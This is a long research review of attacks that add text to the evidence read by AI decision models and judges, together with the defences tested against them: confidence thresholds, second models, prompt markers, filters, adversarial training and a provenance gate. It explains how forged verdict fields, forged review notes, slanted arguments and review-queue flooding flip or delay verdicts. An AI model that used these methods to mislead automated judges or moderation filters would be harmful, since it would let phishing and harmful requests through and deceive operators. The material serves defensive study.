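The first row is less informative than it looks because Wu and Lim measured the lead with the original attack text already in place, and 9 of the 18 successes had occurred by then. The second row shows a more interesting pattern. Where the safe action had a clear lead, attackers who wrote most of the result succeeded in about 14% of cases and the others in 0.2%. This pattern needs confirming on new cases because it rests on few successes and Wu and Lim looked for it after the experiment.

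### Why the rate was so low

Wu and Lim's rate of 3.5% is probably so far below the 31.6% to 61.4% that other searches achieved on Jev because the attackers had very different texts to work with. Their program could vary the framing of a request and repeat it, but it couldn't write a reason fitted to the case, whereas the generators in the Slot Attack and JevOut can. Its starting rate is close to the rate for bare commands on Jev in Birur and colleagues' test with fixed texts.

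Jev also had plenty of evidence in the record, which still contained the user's request in a field the attacker couldn't edit. The attacker's action had nothing to do with that request. The Slot Attack rarely misrouted complaints on Jev, perhaps for the same reason.

A low attack success rate on one set of tasks is weak evidence of a low rate on another. Agent tasks aren't inherently safe, since Wang, Li and colleagues' attack made Jev choose the wrong tool in more than half of their agent tasks. Plain commands can also work. When Lan and colleagues placed one in the evidence, Jev gave the wrong answer they had chosen on 20.3% of the items it had previously judged correctly.

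It is also unclear whether the typed output contributed to the low rate, because Wu and Lim tested only Jev. Li and colleagues turned cases from the same collection into choices between two actions, and gave 100 of them to Jev and to five chat models acting as judges. None of the six chose the attacker's action more than 1% of the time. The chat models wrote their answers and probabilities as ordinary text, so they resisted these attacks just as well without a typed output.

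The attack moved Jev's probabilities the most, raising the average probability of the attacker's action by 6.4 percentage points, compared with at most 1.5 on any chat model. Jev may be more easily influenced, or its probabilities may just register slighter shifts when they are close to zero, and Li and colleagues' data don't settle which. They also increased the number of options to 8, 16 and 32 in 50 cases, and Jev never chose the attacker's action.

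### The same attacks on other kinds of judge

Li and colleagues designed their study to compare kinds of judge under equal conditions. Each judge received the same added text and the same policy for turning its probabilities into an action. On two other tasks, moderation of harmful requests and detection of phishing, the strongest attacks against Jev gave these results:

| Attack | Jev 1.13 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Three GLM models |
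|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, narrowed to a general explanation of motives | 9% | 56% | 54% | 15–28% |
| Phishing e-mail with two forged verdicts | 29% | 33% | 28% | 8–11% |

For each judge, the percentage is the share of originally flagged items that it let through after the attack. Jev did much better than the GPT models on the first task. On the second, it did about as well as the GPT models and worse than the GLM models, which are openly downloadable models from China. Jev's 29% is based on only 62 e-mails, so the true rate could be anywhere from 18% to 40%.

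Jev's lead on the first task may be smaller than it appears. The added sentence is only a question about why someone might do the harmful thing, and a judge that lets it through isn't necessarily wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that Jev scores the harmful request inside the message, while the chat models score the answer being requested. Jev is also stricter with harmless requests, flagging 27% of them compared with 9% to 17% for the chat models.

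Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta that returns a single label, had the simplest output of the judges in the study and was the easiest to manipulate. After Li and colleagues added a sentence presenting each phishing e-mail as a training example, it missed 62% of the e-mails it had previously caught. Jev and Prompt Guard 2, another small classifier from Meta, also have restricted outputs, but the same sentence had no effect on Jev and made Prompt Guard 2 flag more attacks in a related task.

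Structured input can also give an attacker something to imitate. Jev accepts evidence as named fields, so Li and colleagues added false fields to the phishing e-mails. Fields that gave a verdict on the e-mail, such as a clean result from a spam check, got 10% to 24% of the flagged e-mails through. Fields that claimed an administrator's approval or imitated a system message got only 3% to 5% through. A sender usually controls the text of an e-mail but not the fields around it, so this attack works only if the application lets outside data become separate fields.

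These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the output format, because Jev, the chat models and the classifiers differ in size, training and almost everything else. A better test would compare two output formats in the same model.

### One model through two interfaces

Birur and colleagues came closest to testing this when they ran the Slot Attack on GPT-6 Luna through both the Decisions API and OpenAI's ordinary chat interface, using the same records and targets. In the chat interface, they repeated the search at three levels of reasoning effort.

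| Interface | Targeted success | Full control | Accuracy under attack | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions API | 88.2% | 77.2% | 1.7% | $0.0067 |
| Chat, no reasoning | 76.5% | 45.2% | 7.5% | $0.0478 |
| Chat, low effort | 61.3% | 36.0% | 14.2% | $0.0593 |
| Chat, high effort | 59.9% | 33.1% | 17.1% | $0.0603 |

The attack worked more often through the interface that restricts the model to permitted answers than through chat. A successful attack through chat also cost at least seven times as much, mainly because each trial took nine calls. The chat costs cover only input tokens, so the real difference is larger.

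The difference between the interfaces is unlikely to be due to chance. Among the pairs of a record and a wrong answer that both interfaces initially judged correctly, manipulation succeeded only through the Decisions API in 178 cases and only through chat without reasoning in 70. When chat used reasoning, the counts were 315 for the Decisions API alone and 37 for chat alone.

Full control differs by 32 percentage points between the first two rows, while targeted success differs by only 12. The larger gap could arise without a special weakness in the Decisions API, because full control requires the attack to succeed for every wrong answer. If a record had five wrong answers and the attack succeeded independently for each, a targeted success rate of 88.2% would give full control on 53% of records, and a rate of 76.5% would give it on 26%.

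Birur and colleagues also took the texts they had fitted to the Decisions API and sent them unchanged through chat. Only 28.0% reached their target, compared with 76.5% of texts fitted to chat. An attacker who practises on one interface would therefore lose much of the benefit on the other, even if both use the same model.

### What the comparison can't show

Birur and colleagues write in their introduction that the more restricted interface "is not the safer one", which is a fair description of these two products under this attack. But the comparison isn't evidence that restricting the output itself made the model weaker, because, as the researchers acknowledge, the interfaces differ in several other ways.

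One difference is that the model received the options through chat as lettered descriptions without their names, while the added texts often used those names. A claim that the correct answer is some label is probably less persuasive when that label isn't on the model's list. This could have lowered every success rate on chat, and the transfer rate most of all.

The Decisions API also gave the search more precise feedback, because it reports probabilities to two decimal places. On chat, the search estimated each probability from nine replies, so the estimate could change only in steps of one ninth. Some of the attacks that failed on chat might have succeeded with finer feedback.

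OpenAI may also prepare the model differently for each interface. The chat requests had no system prompt, while the Decisions API may add hidden instructions that present the record as authoritative. Training the model to report accurate probabilities might have made it respond more strongly to confident statements. Birur and colleagues raise both possibilities but can't test them from outside OpenAI, or confirm that the two interfaces use the same weights.

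Finally, both the chat and Decisions API versions of the task gave the model a fixed set of answers, but only the Decisions API enforced it. In chat, the model was told to reply with one letter. To isolate the effect of enforcement, a researcher could run a downloadable model twice with the same prompt, option names and added texts, blocking all other outputs in only one of the runs. If the answer is a single letter, the scores imply that the leading permitted answer would be the same in both runs. Blocking would matter only when the model would otherwise have given an answer outside the set.

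The comparison shows that restricting a model to a fixed list of answers is not enough to prevent manipulation. Birur and colleagues obtained the exact wrong answer they wanted in nearly nine of ten attempts, and every one of those answers was a valid option on the list.

### How the question and the options are written

Operators still choose the form of the question, and this can matter more than whether the output is typed. Lan and colleagues gave Jev several tasks both as a choice between labels and as yes/no questions. On film reviews, their added texts changed 2.0% of its correct verdicts when it chose between labels and 57.1% when it answered yes/no questions. For spam messages, the rates were 41.7% and 83.7%. For customer service decisions, the rate was higher with labels (36.4%) than with yes/no questions (7.7%), though only about a dozen items were involved. All these rates include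 texts placed in the operator's question, so they overstate what an outsider could do. They also don't show that either form is safer in general.

Changing the form of a question can also weaken an attack prepared for the original form. Lan and colleagues made small wording changes to documents to mislead Jev when it chose between labels, and these succeeded in 28.7% of cases. When they asked yes/no questions about the same altered documents, the success rate was 20.3%.

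Option names also matter. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* tests whether decision models follow an option's definition or its name. In one task, "no" means a record needs no human attention and "yes" means a person should inspect it. The researchers swapped the two definitions and stated the new pairing in the input. A model that follows the definitions should then return the other name.

They did this on 1,200 questions about invoices, agents' actions, security alerts and customer service. The table shows how often the model chose a different definition after the swap. Open-Jev, a downloadable decision model, answered 600 additional questions.

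| Option names | Laya | Jev | Open-Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes and no | 76.9% | 32.5% | 19.5% |
| 0 and 1 | 6.5% | 2.1% | 3.6% |

Every answer was still one of the permitted options, so checking the output's type would not have revealed a problem. Laya scored a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case 93.8% of the time before the swap, but only 23.2% of the time afterwards. Guessing would give 50%, so after the swap Laya was ranking the cases largely in reverse rather than just being less certain.

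The researchers made these swaps themselves, which a complainant couldn't do. The finding could still matter for attacks through the evidence, because many of the most effective texts name the answer the attacker wants. If models give too much weight to names, neutral names such as 0 and 1 might make those texts less effective. GPT-6 Luna was harder to attack through chat, where it never saw the names, but other differences between the interfaces could also explain that.

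Neutral names can make ordinary verdicts less accurate. Replacing the option names with letters cut Laya's accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8% on 683 questions with three to sixteen options, even though the definitions stayed the same. Neutral names made almost no difference to accuracy on Jev's yes/no questions.

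## Whether confidence thresholds and second models catch it

Limiting a model to a fixed set of answers doesn't stop a document from changing its verdict, so operators need another way to detect the change. Many set a confidence threshold and send any verdict below it to a person. Hu and colleagues cite an example from TypeSafe's documentation in which a bank's software approves a transfer when the reported confidence is above 0.9 and defers to a person when it is below 0.5. For yes/no questions, a person might decide every case with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7.

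The right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Let $r$ be the cost of a review, $w$ the cost of a wrong verdict and $p$ the chance that the verdict is right. Accepting the verdict without review is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,w < r, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > 1-\frac{r}{w}$$

If a review costs $2 and a wrong verdict costs $20, it is worth reviewing any verdict whose reported probability of being right is below 0.9. This works only if the reported probability is close to the real one. An operator can check that on ordinary records, but an attacker who writes part of a record can raise the reported probability of a wrong verdict.

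### The case for thresholds

The best evidence for the design comes from *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from Datadog's study of almost the same name. Jev 1.13 handled tasks such as judging which of two answers was better or whether an answer agreed with a source. When Jev's highest probability fell below a threshold, the case went to a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, instead of a person. Jev cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments and GPT-6 Astra cost $12.18.

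Jev's probabilities helped predict its mistakes. It was right on 55.1% of the items where its highest probability was below 0.6, and on 97.8% of those where it was 1.00. The researchers chose a threshold of 0.9 on 96 pairs of answers and then applied it to 1,610 new pairs. Jev's highest probability met the threshold on 68.5% of these, and the remaining pairs contained 85% of its errors. With GPT-6 Astra judging the remaining pairs, the two models together scored 93.4%, at 41% of the cost of using GPT-6 Astra alone, which scored 92.5%.

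In a live test on harder material, Jev alone scored 76.1% and GPT-6 Astra scored 90.2%. With stricter thresholds, the two models combined matched GPT-6 Astra's score, but 74% of the pairs went to GPT-6 Astra.

The closest case to an attack was a set of pairs in which the wrong answer was written more elaborately, though none of the material was written to mislead Jev. Among verdicts that Jev gave with a confidence of 0.9 or above, 7.9% were wrong on these pairs, compared with 1.5% on pairs in which the better answer was more elaborate. Li, Miao and colleagues conclude that the method works poorly where Jev is "confidently misled", which is what an attacker wants.

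### How far added text has to move the probability

Suppose Jev gives the leaked key a probability of 0.95 for "real credential" and 0.05 for "placeholder or test", the only two possible answers, and the confidence threshold is 0.85. The correct answer's lead, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, is $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$. The push is the amount by which added text reduces this lead.

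| Push | Real credential | Placeholder or test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | software applies the correct verdict |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.28 | the attack fails, but a person has to review the case |
| 3.5 | 0.36 | 0.64 | the verdict flips, and a person reviews it |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.96 | software applies the wrong verdict |

A push of 2.94 makes the wrong answer as likely as the right one, but it takes a push of 4.68 to bring the wrong answer to 0.85. A threshold of 0.85 therefore makes the attack harder but not impossible. The real attacks on the leaked key reached 0.84 and 0.80 on the two versions of Jev. A threshold of 0.85 would have sent both cases to a person, while a threshold of 0.80 would have let both through.

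### Wrong verdicts that pass the threshold

Birur and colleagues tested a confidence threshold of 0.85 against the Slot Attack. Among pairs of a record and a wrong answer where the model's original verdict had reached the threshold, they counted how often the attacker's answer reached it too. The rate was between 0.3% and 4.9% on both versions of Jev, strands-2B and clef. It was about one in five on decider-4b and GPT-6 Luna, and nearly nine in ten on GLiNER2.5. The median probability of a hijacked answer was 0.61 to 0.75 on the first four models and 0.99 on GLiNER2.5.

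The low rates probably make the threshold look safer than it is, because the search wasn't set up to beat it. The search could stop once the target's margin passed 0.20, which means a probability of only 0.55 when there are two possible answers. An attacker who expected a threshold would keep searching, and Birur and colleagues didn't test how often that would succeed. Some of their texts still reached high probabilities. One got Jev 1.13 to misclassify a message with a confidence of 0.92, and another got Jev 1.14 to name the wrong file for a bug fix with a confidence of 0.96.

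The rates also count each wrong answer separately. Someone who would accept any wrong answer has several chances on the same record.

A wide initial lead made attacks less likely to succeed on Jev but made little difference on GPT-6 Luna. Birur and colleagues divided the pairs into four groups by the size of the lead before the attack. On Jev, the success rate fell from 62% in the group with the smallest leads to 21% in the group with the largest. On GPT-6 Luna, the four rates were 89%, 88%, 92% and 84%.

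One possible explanation is that added text shifts Jev's scores by only a limited amount, which isn't enough to overturn a large lead. With GPT-6 Luna, a forged decision may instead outweigh nearly everything else in the record. This would fit its weakness to forged review notes, but Birur and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Another possibility is that Jev's widest leads occur on records that leave little doubt about the answer. In any case, an operator who receives a document already containing the attacker's text sees only the final probability, not the lead before the text was added.

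Hu and colleagues found that wrong verdicts passed a confidence threshold at a higher rate on Jev 1.13. They took correct choices and ratings with a confidence of at least 0.8, then applied the attacks from their benchmark. Afterwards, 41.3% of the verdicts fell below the threshold. Of the verdicts that still passed, 23.5% were wrong, so software using the threshold would have acted on a wrong verdict in 13.8% of all attacked cases. For texts imitating an administrator's notice, 95.7% of the verdicts that passed were wrong.

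Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduced the share of wrong automatic verdicts to about 3%, but software could then settle only 37.7% of cases. When the texts found against Jev were used on other models at a threshold of 0.8, wrong automatic verdicts made up 2.5% of attacked cases on Kev-4B and 33.3% on Decider-4B. However, about half of Kev-4B's verdicts had to go to a person.

These results aren't directly comparable with those for the Slot Attack, because the texts and tasks differ. Hu and colleagues also used Jev's separate confidence value, whose formula TypeSafe hasn't published. Li, Miao and colleagues found that this value ranks cases in nearly the same order as the highest probability does, but 0.8 on one scale doesn't necessarily correspond to 0.8 on the other.

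Arguments that add no facts can get past a threshold too. Wang and colleagues tested a threshold and several other defences against LEVER. The threshold sent a person any choice or rating with a confidence below 0.8, and any yes/no answer with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. When they replayed 75 successful attacks on Jev, the threshold stopped 48 (64%).

The band for yes/no questions was almost useless in this test because Wang and colleagues count a yes/no flip only if the probability passes 0.5 by at least 0.1, which puts it outside the band or at its very edge. Twenty of the 75 attacks involved yes/no questions, and these probably account for most of the 27 that got through. A wider band would have caught more of them but also sent more cases without an attack to a person.

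The threshold was less effective when LEVER searched again with it in place. On a subset of 60 records, successes fell from 21 to 13, a drop of 38%. Even without an attack, the threshold sent 56 of 216 correct verdicts (26%) to a person.

### Filling the review queue

An attack that fails to change a verdict can still create work for reviewers. In tests by Birur and colleagues, failed attacks pushed 66% to 91% of the confident verdicts they targeted below 0.85 confidence, depending on the model. Hu and colleagues consider that an attacker may aim only to overload the reviewers, without caring about any particular verdict.

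A hypothetical company receives 1,000 alerts a day about possible leaked keys. Normally, 900 verdicts meet the confidence threshold, and the other 100 go to a team that can review 150 a day. An attacker then adds text to 200 of the 900 alerts. Four of those verdicts become wrong but still meet the threshold, and 36 become wrong and fall below it. Of the 160 that stay correct, 120 fall below the threshold and 40 still meet it.

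| Alerts per day | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict applied automatically | 900 | 744 |
| Sent to the team | 100 | 256 |
| Reviewed | 100 | 150 |
| Left unreviewed | 0 | 106 |

If the company lets unreviewed alerts wait, the backlog grows by 106 a day, and any real keys in it stay usable. If it instead applies the model's verdicts to them, and the team picked its 150 cases at random, about 15 of the 36 flips that the threshold caught still take effect. This raises the number of wrong verdicts applied from 4 to about 19.

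At these rates, altering 65 alerts would use up the team's spare capacity. A customer with one complaint couldn't do this, but someone who can submit code or send messages in bulk might. The texts would be cheap, since the Slot Attack cost about half a cent per search. Birur and colleagues point out that a higher threshold catches more wrong verdicts but makes this problem worse, because it lets an attacker send more cases to the team.

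A reviewer who opens an altered record would probably notice a Slot Attack, but LEVER's comments would be harder to spot because they read like ordinary opinions.

### Asking a second model

An operator could replace the reviewers with a second model, as Li, Miao and colleagues did. But their second model receives only the cases where the first model's confidence falls below the threshold, so it never checks a wrong verdict that passes. To check those verdicts too, the operator would have to run the second model on every case and give up most of the savings.

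A second model also helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes. When Jev's highest probability was 1.00, Jev and GPT-6 Astra were both right or both wrong on all but 2 of 2,332 items. Checking these verdicts with a second model would have changed almost nothing, although some of the shared errors were probably mistakes in the reference labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev with three cheap language models, which repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors, according to Li, Miao and colleagues. Neither study involved attacks on the models.

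Birur and colleagues provide evidence on whether models share weaknesses under attack. All seven of their models initially gave the correct verdict on 641 pairs of a record and a wrong answer. The Slot Attack succeeded against all seven models on 72 of these pairs, and against at least one model on every pair.

Attacks succeeded against all seven models on 72 pairs, which is more than chance would explain. If the models' weaknesses were unrelated, multiplying the overall attack success rates would give about 20 such pairs. Some records therefore seem to be easy to attack whichever model is used. No pair resisted attack on all seven models, but this is less informative because attacks on GLiNER2.5 alone succeeded on 99.4% of its pairs.

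The search wrote a separate text for each model, so neither figure shows that one text can fool them all. An operator who asks two models gives both the same document, so the attacker needs a text that works on both. Evidence is mixed on whether a text works outside the setting it was written for. Most texts fitted to GPT-6 Luna's Decisions API failed through its chat interface, but the texts that Hu and colleagues found against Jev still worked fairly often on eight other models.

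*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports a case where a second model would have helped. An evaluator's note added to the text succeeded in 23.3% of attempts when Jev 1.14 chose between answers, compared with at most 4.2% on three other judges. Another judge would therefore have disagreed in most of the cases where the note succeeded with Jev, and the operator could have sent those cases to a person.

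When the judges worked through a checklist, the same note's success rate fell to 4.9% on Jev but rose from 4.2% to 9.6% on d1, one of the other three. An operator therefore can't choose a second model based on how well it resists attacks in a different set-up.

An attacker who can query both models could also keep only the texts that fool both, whereas Birur and colleagues searched against one model at a time. An attacker who fools only one model still creates a disagreement, which adds a case to the review queue.

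## Defences that read the untrusted text and defences that leave it out

A confidence threshold and a second model both act on answers from a model that has read the attacker's text, so a better-crafted text can get past them. The same is true of most defences that operators add to a prompt or developers train into a model. The alternative is to reach the verdict without the attacker's text, which no wording can defeat, but this works only if the operator has something else to judge.

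### Warnings and markers in the prompt

Wang and colleagues tested four changes to the prompt as defences against LEVER, their attack with comments that add no facts:

- A warning tells the model that the outside comments are unverified opinions and must not change its answer.
- Delimiters enclose the comments in special symbols, and the prompt tells the model to obey nothing between them.
- Datamarking replaces every space in the comments with an unusual character, so that the marking runs through the whole text.
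- The "sandwich" defence repeats the task after the comments.

Each defence was tested on Jev in two ways. The replay test reused the 75 texts that had already changed a verdict, this time with the defence in place. The adaptive test ran LEVER again from the start on about 60 records, so that LEVER could fit its comments to the defence.

| Defence | Replayed attacks blocked | Verdicts flipped by a new search, without and with the defence | Reduction |
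|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 41 of 75 (55%) | 20 and 14 | 30% |
| Delimiters | 43 of 75 (57%) | 20 and 14 | 30% |
| Datamarking | 37 of 75 (49%) | 21 and 16 | 24% |
| Repeated task | 31 of 75 (41%) | 21 and 13 | 38% |

For every defence except the repeated task, the replay test showed about twice as much protection as the adaptive test. A text fitted to one prompt can fail on another even if the new prompt offers no protection, so a replay test overstates the protection from any defence that changes the prompt. With a defence in place, LEVER still flipped 22% to 27% of the verdicts, compared with about 35% without one. Wang and colleagues ran the adaptive test once per defence, and the results differ by at most three flips, so they don't show which of the four is best.

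The defences had little effect on accuracy for ordinary records. Jev answered 219 of 300 questions correctly without a defence, 220 with the warning and 214 with the delimiters. But a defence that helps one model may not help another. Datamarking blocked more replayed attacks than the other three defences on the smallest version of kev (27 of 52) and fewer than any of them on the largest (8 of 43). The warning blocked only 2 of 57 on strands-decider.

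Prompt defences also did poorly in real software. Luo, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Nudge the Judge*, examined open-source programs that use Jev and attacked ten popular ones with 183 test cases. Without a defence, the attacks changed the program's decision in 78.7% of cases. Delimiters, the best of seven existing defences, lowered this rate only to 68.9%, and rewording the untrusted text made the result slightly worse. These rates count every changed decision, including any that the altered text might have justified.

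A more determined attacker can do better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. On agent tasks, a fixed collection of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting (the family that includes delimiters and datamarking) and the sandwich defence, but a search fitted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. These attackers wanted an agent to carry out an action, and they had far more computing power than LEVER, which used a small writing model and at most 100 queries per record. The 24% to 38% reductions on Jev are therefore better read as what a modest attacker would face.

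### Filters

A filter inspects the text before the main model uses it. Wang and colleagues' filter asked Jev whether any comment changed or reinterpreted the question's rule, and discarded the comments if the answer was yes. It blocked 49 of the 75 replayed attacks and cut the successes of a new search from 21 to 8, more than any of the prompt changes. It caught 46 of 51 comments that reinterpreted the criterion. In six of the eight remaining successes, LEVER had switched to other kinds of argument. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how many helpful comments the filter would discard.

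Nasr and colleagues tested four commercial or freely available prompt-injection detectors. Their search got past three more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary business notes, so a detector strict enough to block them would also have blocked many legitimate documents. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unskilled attackers.

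Filters also can't always identify an attack by reading the text, because an honest author and an attacker can write the same sentence. *SMSR* (2026) proves that, for agents that store text in long-term memory, a deterministic filter that judges only content can't guarantee safety in the worst case, because an attacker can write a fluent, relevant passage that makes a false claim. The proof assumes that the filter accepts any sufficiently fluent and relevant text, since a filter that rejected everything would be safe but useless. *SMSR* concludes that a system has to record the source of each text at the time of writing.

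### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

Developers can also change the model itself. Two methods from 2024, StruQ and SecAlign, train a model to separate the operator's instructions from the data. StruQ reserves special tokens to mark where the data begins and removes any imitations of them from the data. It then trains the model to respond correctly to both ordinary and attacked inputs. SecAlign also trains the model to avoid the response the attacker wanted. Both methods need access to the model's weights, so a company that rents Jev can't apply them.

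In *May I have your Attention?* (2025), handwritten attacks on StruQ succeeded close to 0% of the time, but an attack that used the model's weights to optimise its text succeeded about 60% of the time. Nasr and colleagues later trained a model to write attacks by rewarding it when they worked, and its attacks broke StruQ in every case they tried. Against Meta SecAlign, a larger successor to SecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with a search adapted to the defence.

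The training data may explain much of this. *LocalAlign* (2026) notes that StruQ and Meta SecAlign were trained on handwritten or template-generated injections. A model trained this way can learn what injections usually look like without learning to ignore instructions in general. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this by telling a story in the past tense, without imperatives. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) links the same kind of shortcut to unnecessary refusals and worse results on harmless inputs.

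Even perfect training of this sort would leave much of the problem unsolved, because a forged review note or a slanted argument can change a verdict without containing a command.

### Showing the model examples of attacks

Many operators give a model labelled examples in the prompt, a technique called in-context learning. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICL-Evader*, tested whether some of those examples could teach the model to recognise manipulation. Their classifiers used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with 32 examples per prompt. The attackers couldn't query the model and used three methods:

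- A fake claim states that the text is harmless or positive.
- An imitated template copies the layout of the operator's examples, so that the model treats the harmful text as an example with a label and classifies something harmless instead.
- A buried text surrounds the harmful passage with many harmless ones.

As a defence, He and colleagues replaced 10% to 15% of the examples with attacked texts that carried their true labels. The next table gives the attack's success rate without and with these adversarial demonstrations, measured as the percentage-point fall in the share of harmful or negative texts that the classifier catches.

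| Task | Fake claim | Buried text | Imitated template | Accuracy on ordinary texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 62.2 to 4.6 | 83.2 to 26.2 | 88.4 to 88.4 | 90.4% to 88.0% |
| Illicit advertising | 95.5 to 51.7 | 47.9 to 0.6 | 95.7 to 95.7 | 90.9% to 89.7% |
| Negative opinions | 95.3 to 5.8 | 95.3 to −2.6 | 95.3 to 95.3 | 94.6% to 92.5% |

(In the case with a negative value, the classifier caught more texts than it had before the attack.)

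The cut from 62.2 to 4.6 points, with a loss of only 2.4 points in accuracy, is one of the best results in the table. But the same defence left the fake claim working on about half of the illicit advertisements and did nothing against the imitated template. Written warnings did much worse, lowering the success of fake claims by at most 8.8 points in the settings that kept accuracy within five points of the original.

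The detailed results from He and colleagues don't support their claim that a combination of adversarial demonstrations, warnings and randomised templates stops all three attacks while lowering accuracy by less than five points. For toxic comments, the combination that stopped the imitated template lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, and the one that lowered it by 4.2 points had no effect on that attack. For negative opinions, the imitated template still had a success rate of about 42 points against a combination that lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

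The attackers didn't adapt to the defence either. He and colleagues used different texts for the demonstrations and the test, but the same attack methods, so the model had already seen the kinds of attack it had to recognise. They also tested the defences only on Llama. A larger model, DeepSeek V3.1, needed less help with some attacks, since the fake claim lowered its detection of toxic comments by only 8 points without any defence. The results are good evidence that adversarial demonstrations work better than warnings against a known attack on a small model. To learn more, an operator would need to run a new search for attacks against the defended prompt.

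### How the Provenance Gate works

The defence that Wang and colleagues propose, the Provenance Gate, never asks whether a comment is honest or persuasive. It asks whether the model would reach the same verdict without it. The application has to divide its input into the original record, later entries from authorised sources, such as a designated reviewer, and entries from everybody else. The gate then works as follows:

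1. The application keeps the verdict that the model gave on the record alone.
2. It removes the outside entries and asks the model to judge the record with only the authorised entries. The result is the trusted verdict.
3. In the same query, it asks whether any authorised entry changes the question's rule instead of reporting facts.
4. If the trusted verdict matches the verdict from step 1, the gate returns it. If the two differ, the gate returns the trusted verdict only when the model gives at least a 50% probability that no entry changes the rule. Otherwise the case goes to a person.
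5. If the trusted answer lies exactly on the boundary between two verdicts, a person decides as well.
6. The application compares the trusted verdict with the one the model gives when it sees everything. A difference means that the outside entries would have changed the verdict, and the gate reports this.

A hypothetical case shows why the second step is always necessary when there are authorised entries. A model classifies a leaked key as "placeholder or test" because its file is in a test folder. A company engineer, an authorised source, then reports that the key opened a live payment account. An outside contributor comments that anything in a test folder serves as test data.

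| What the model sees | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Code excerpt alone | placeholder or test |
| Code excerpt, engineer's report and contributor's comment | placeholder or test |
| Code excerpt and engineer's report | real credential |

The first two verdicts match because the contributor has cancelled out the engineer's report, so an application that checked only for a changed verdict would find nothing wrong. The gate compares the first verdict with the third, determines that the engineer reported a fact and didn't change the rule, and returns "real credential". If the engineer had instead written that the company no longer counts keys in test folders, the question about rules should send the case to a person.

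### Why the comments can't affect the result

Let $s$ be the record, $E$ the authorised entries, $U$ the outside entries and $M$ the model's answer. The question about rules gives a result $r$. The gate's output has the form

$$\text{output} = g\big(M(s),\ M(s+E),\ r(s+E)\big)$$

The right-hand side does not contain $U$, so the three inputs and the output stay the same no matter what the outsider writes or how long they search for an attack. The comments can affect only the report in step 6.

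The formula also shows that an operator would get the same protection from outside comments by never giving them to the model. The gate adds a check on authorised entries and a record of attempted manipulation. An attacker could still waste the time of anyone who has to read that record.

Wang and colleagues state two assumptions. The first is that the model gives the same answer to the same input, which is nearly true of Jev. A model whose answers sometimes varied could return a wrong verdict by chance, but an outsider still couldn't steer it. The second is that only the application labels the entries, and that it labels them correctly. Mistakes elsewhere in the application can matter too. *DICE* (2026), which studies attacks on the software between Jev and an application, notes that the final decision can be wrong even when Jev judges the submitted request correctly. It proposes checks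 that keep an answer tied to its context, but these don't establish that the answer is correct either.

The proof also takes the authorised entries as given. If helpful comments have to go through an authorised reviewer, as Wang and colleagues recommend, an attacker can try to persuade that reviewer instead.

### What the tests add to the proof

The gate blocked all 75 replayed attacks on Jev and all 225 on five other models. For Jev, it held back 74 changes and sent the remaining case, the film review whose original score lay exactly between two levels, to a person. Wang and colleagues ran no adaptive attack on the gate, because the proof makes one pointless.

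The perfect score is weaker evidence for the gate than it seems, because any program that ignored the comments would have scored the same. These tests had no authorised entries, so the gate returned the verdict from before the attack, and the researchers had included only records on which that verdict was correct.

A more informative test is whether the gate accepts legitimate changes. Wang and colleagues tested this with one authorised change of fact for each of the 18 rule-based records they had also used to test outsiders' statements.

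| Model | Authorised changes that the gate held back or sent to a person | Accuracy with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0% | 96.7% |
| laya | 0% | 95.7% |
| kev, 4 billion parameters | 0% | 80.0% |
| strands-decider | 6.2% | 77.4% |
| kev, 9 billion parameters | 0% | 75.0% |
| kev, 0.8 billion parameters | 45.5% | 70.3% |

No outside statement changed any model's verdict. The smallest version of kev often misclassified a new fact as a new rule, so the gate would send many harmless cases to a person. These results come from only 18 records, so the 45.5% must be 5 of 11 changes, and the true rate on Jev could still be more than one in ten despite a result of 0 out of 18.

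The gate held back none of the legitimate changes for the largest version of kev, which still reached only 75.0%. The remaining errors presumably come from authorised changes that the model did not act on. Without the gate, this model had followed none of the outside statements, but that apparent resistance may come partly from giving little weight to anything added after the record. The gate protects a verdict from outsiders, but it can't make the model use the engineer's report.

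### When the whole document comes from the attacker

The gate needs a record that the attacker didn't write. LEVER's test material provided one, because the passages, stories and film reviews were fixed and the attacker could only comment on them. Some real systems also have such a record. A ticketing system, for example, often logs which employee or customer wrote each reply.

Many of the documents that models judge have no such trusted part. The applicant writes the whole résumé, the authors write the whole manuscript, and the customer writes the whole complaint. An operator who treats a résumé as the trusted record also trusts any manipulation in it, while one who removes it as an outside entry leaves the model with only the job advertisement.

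The same problem arises in Birur and colleagues' test with a leaked key. The added sentence shared a field with the code, so the gate could not have removed the sentence without also removing the code. They advise treating the evidence as untrusted and repeating attacks on the operator's own tasks after each model update. With both measures in place, the operator still would not know which part of the field to believe.

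Luo and colleagues inspected 356 popular Jev projects and found that 228 (64%) passed outside text to a judgment open to attack. They confirmed the route by placing a harmless marker in the outside text, running the program, and checking that the marker reached Jev. In one share-trading program, Jev reported bad news about the market with a confidence of 0.70. After an attacker altered a web page, the confidence fell to 0.16, below the program's threshold of 0.5, and the program discarded the warning. The program could not have left the news out, because the news was what Jev had to assess.

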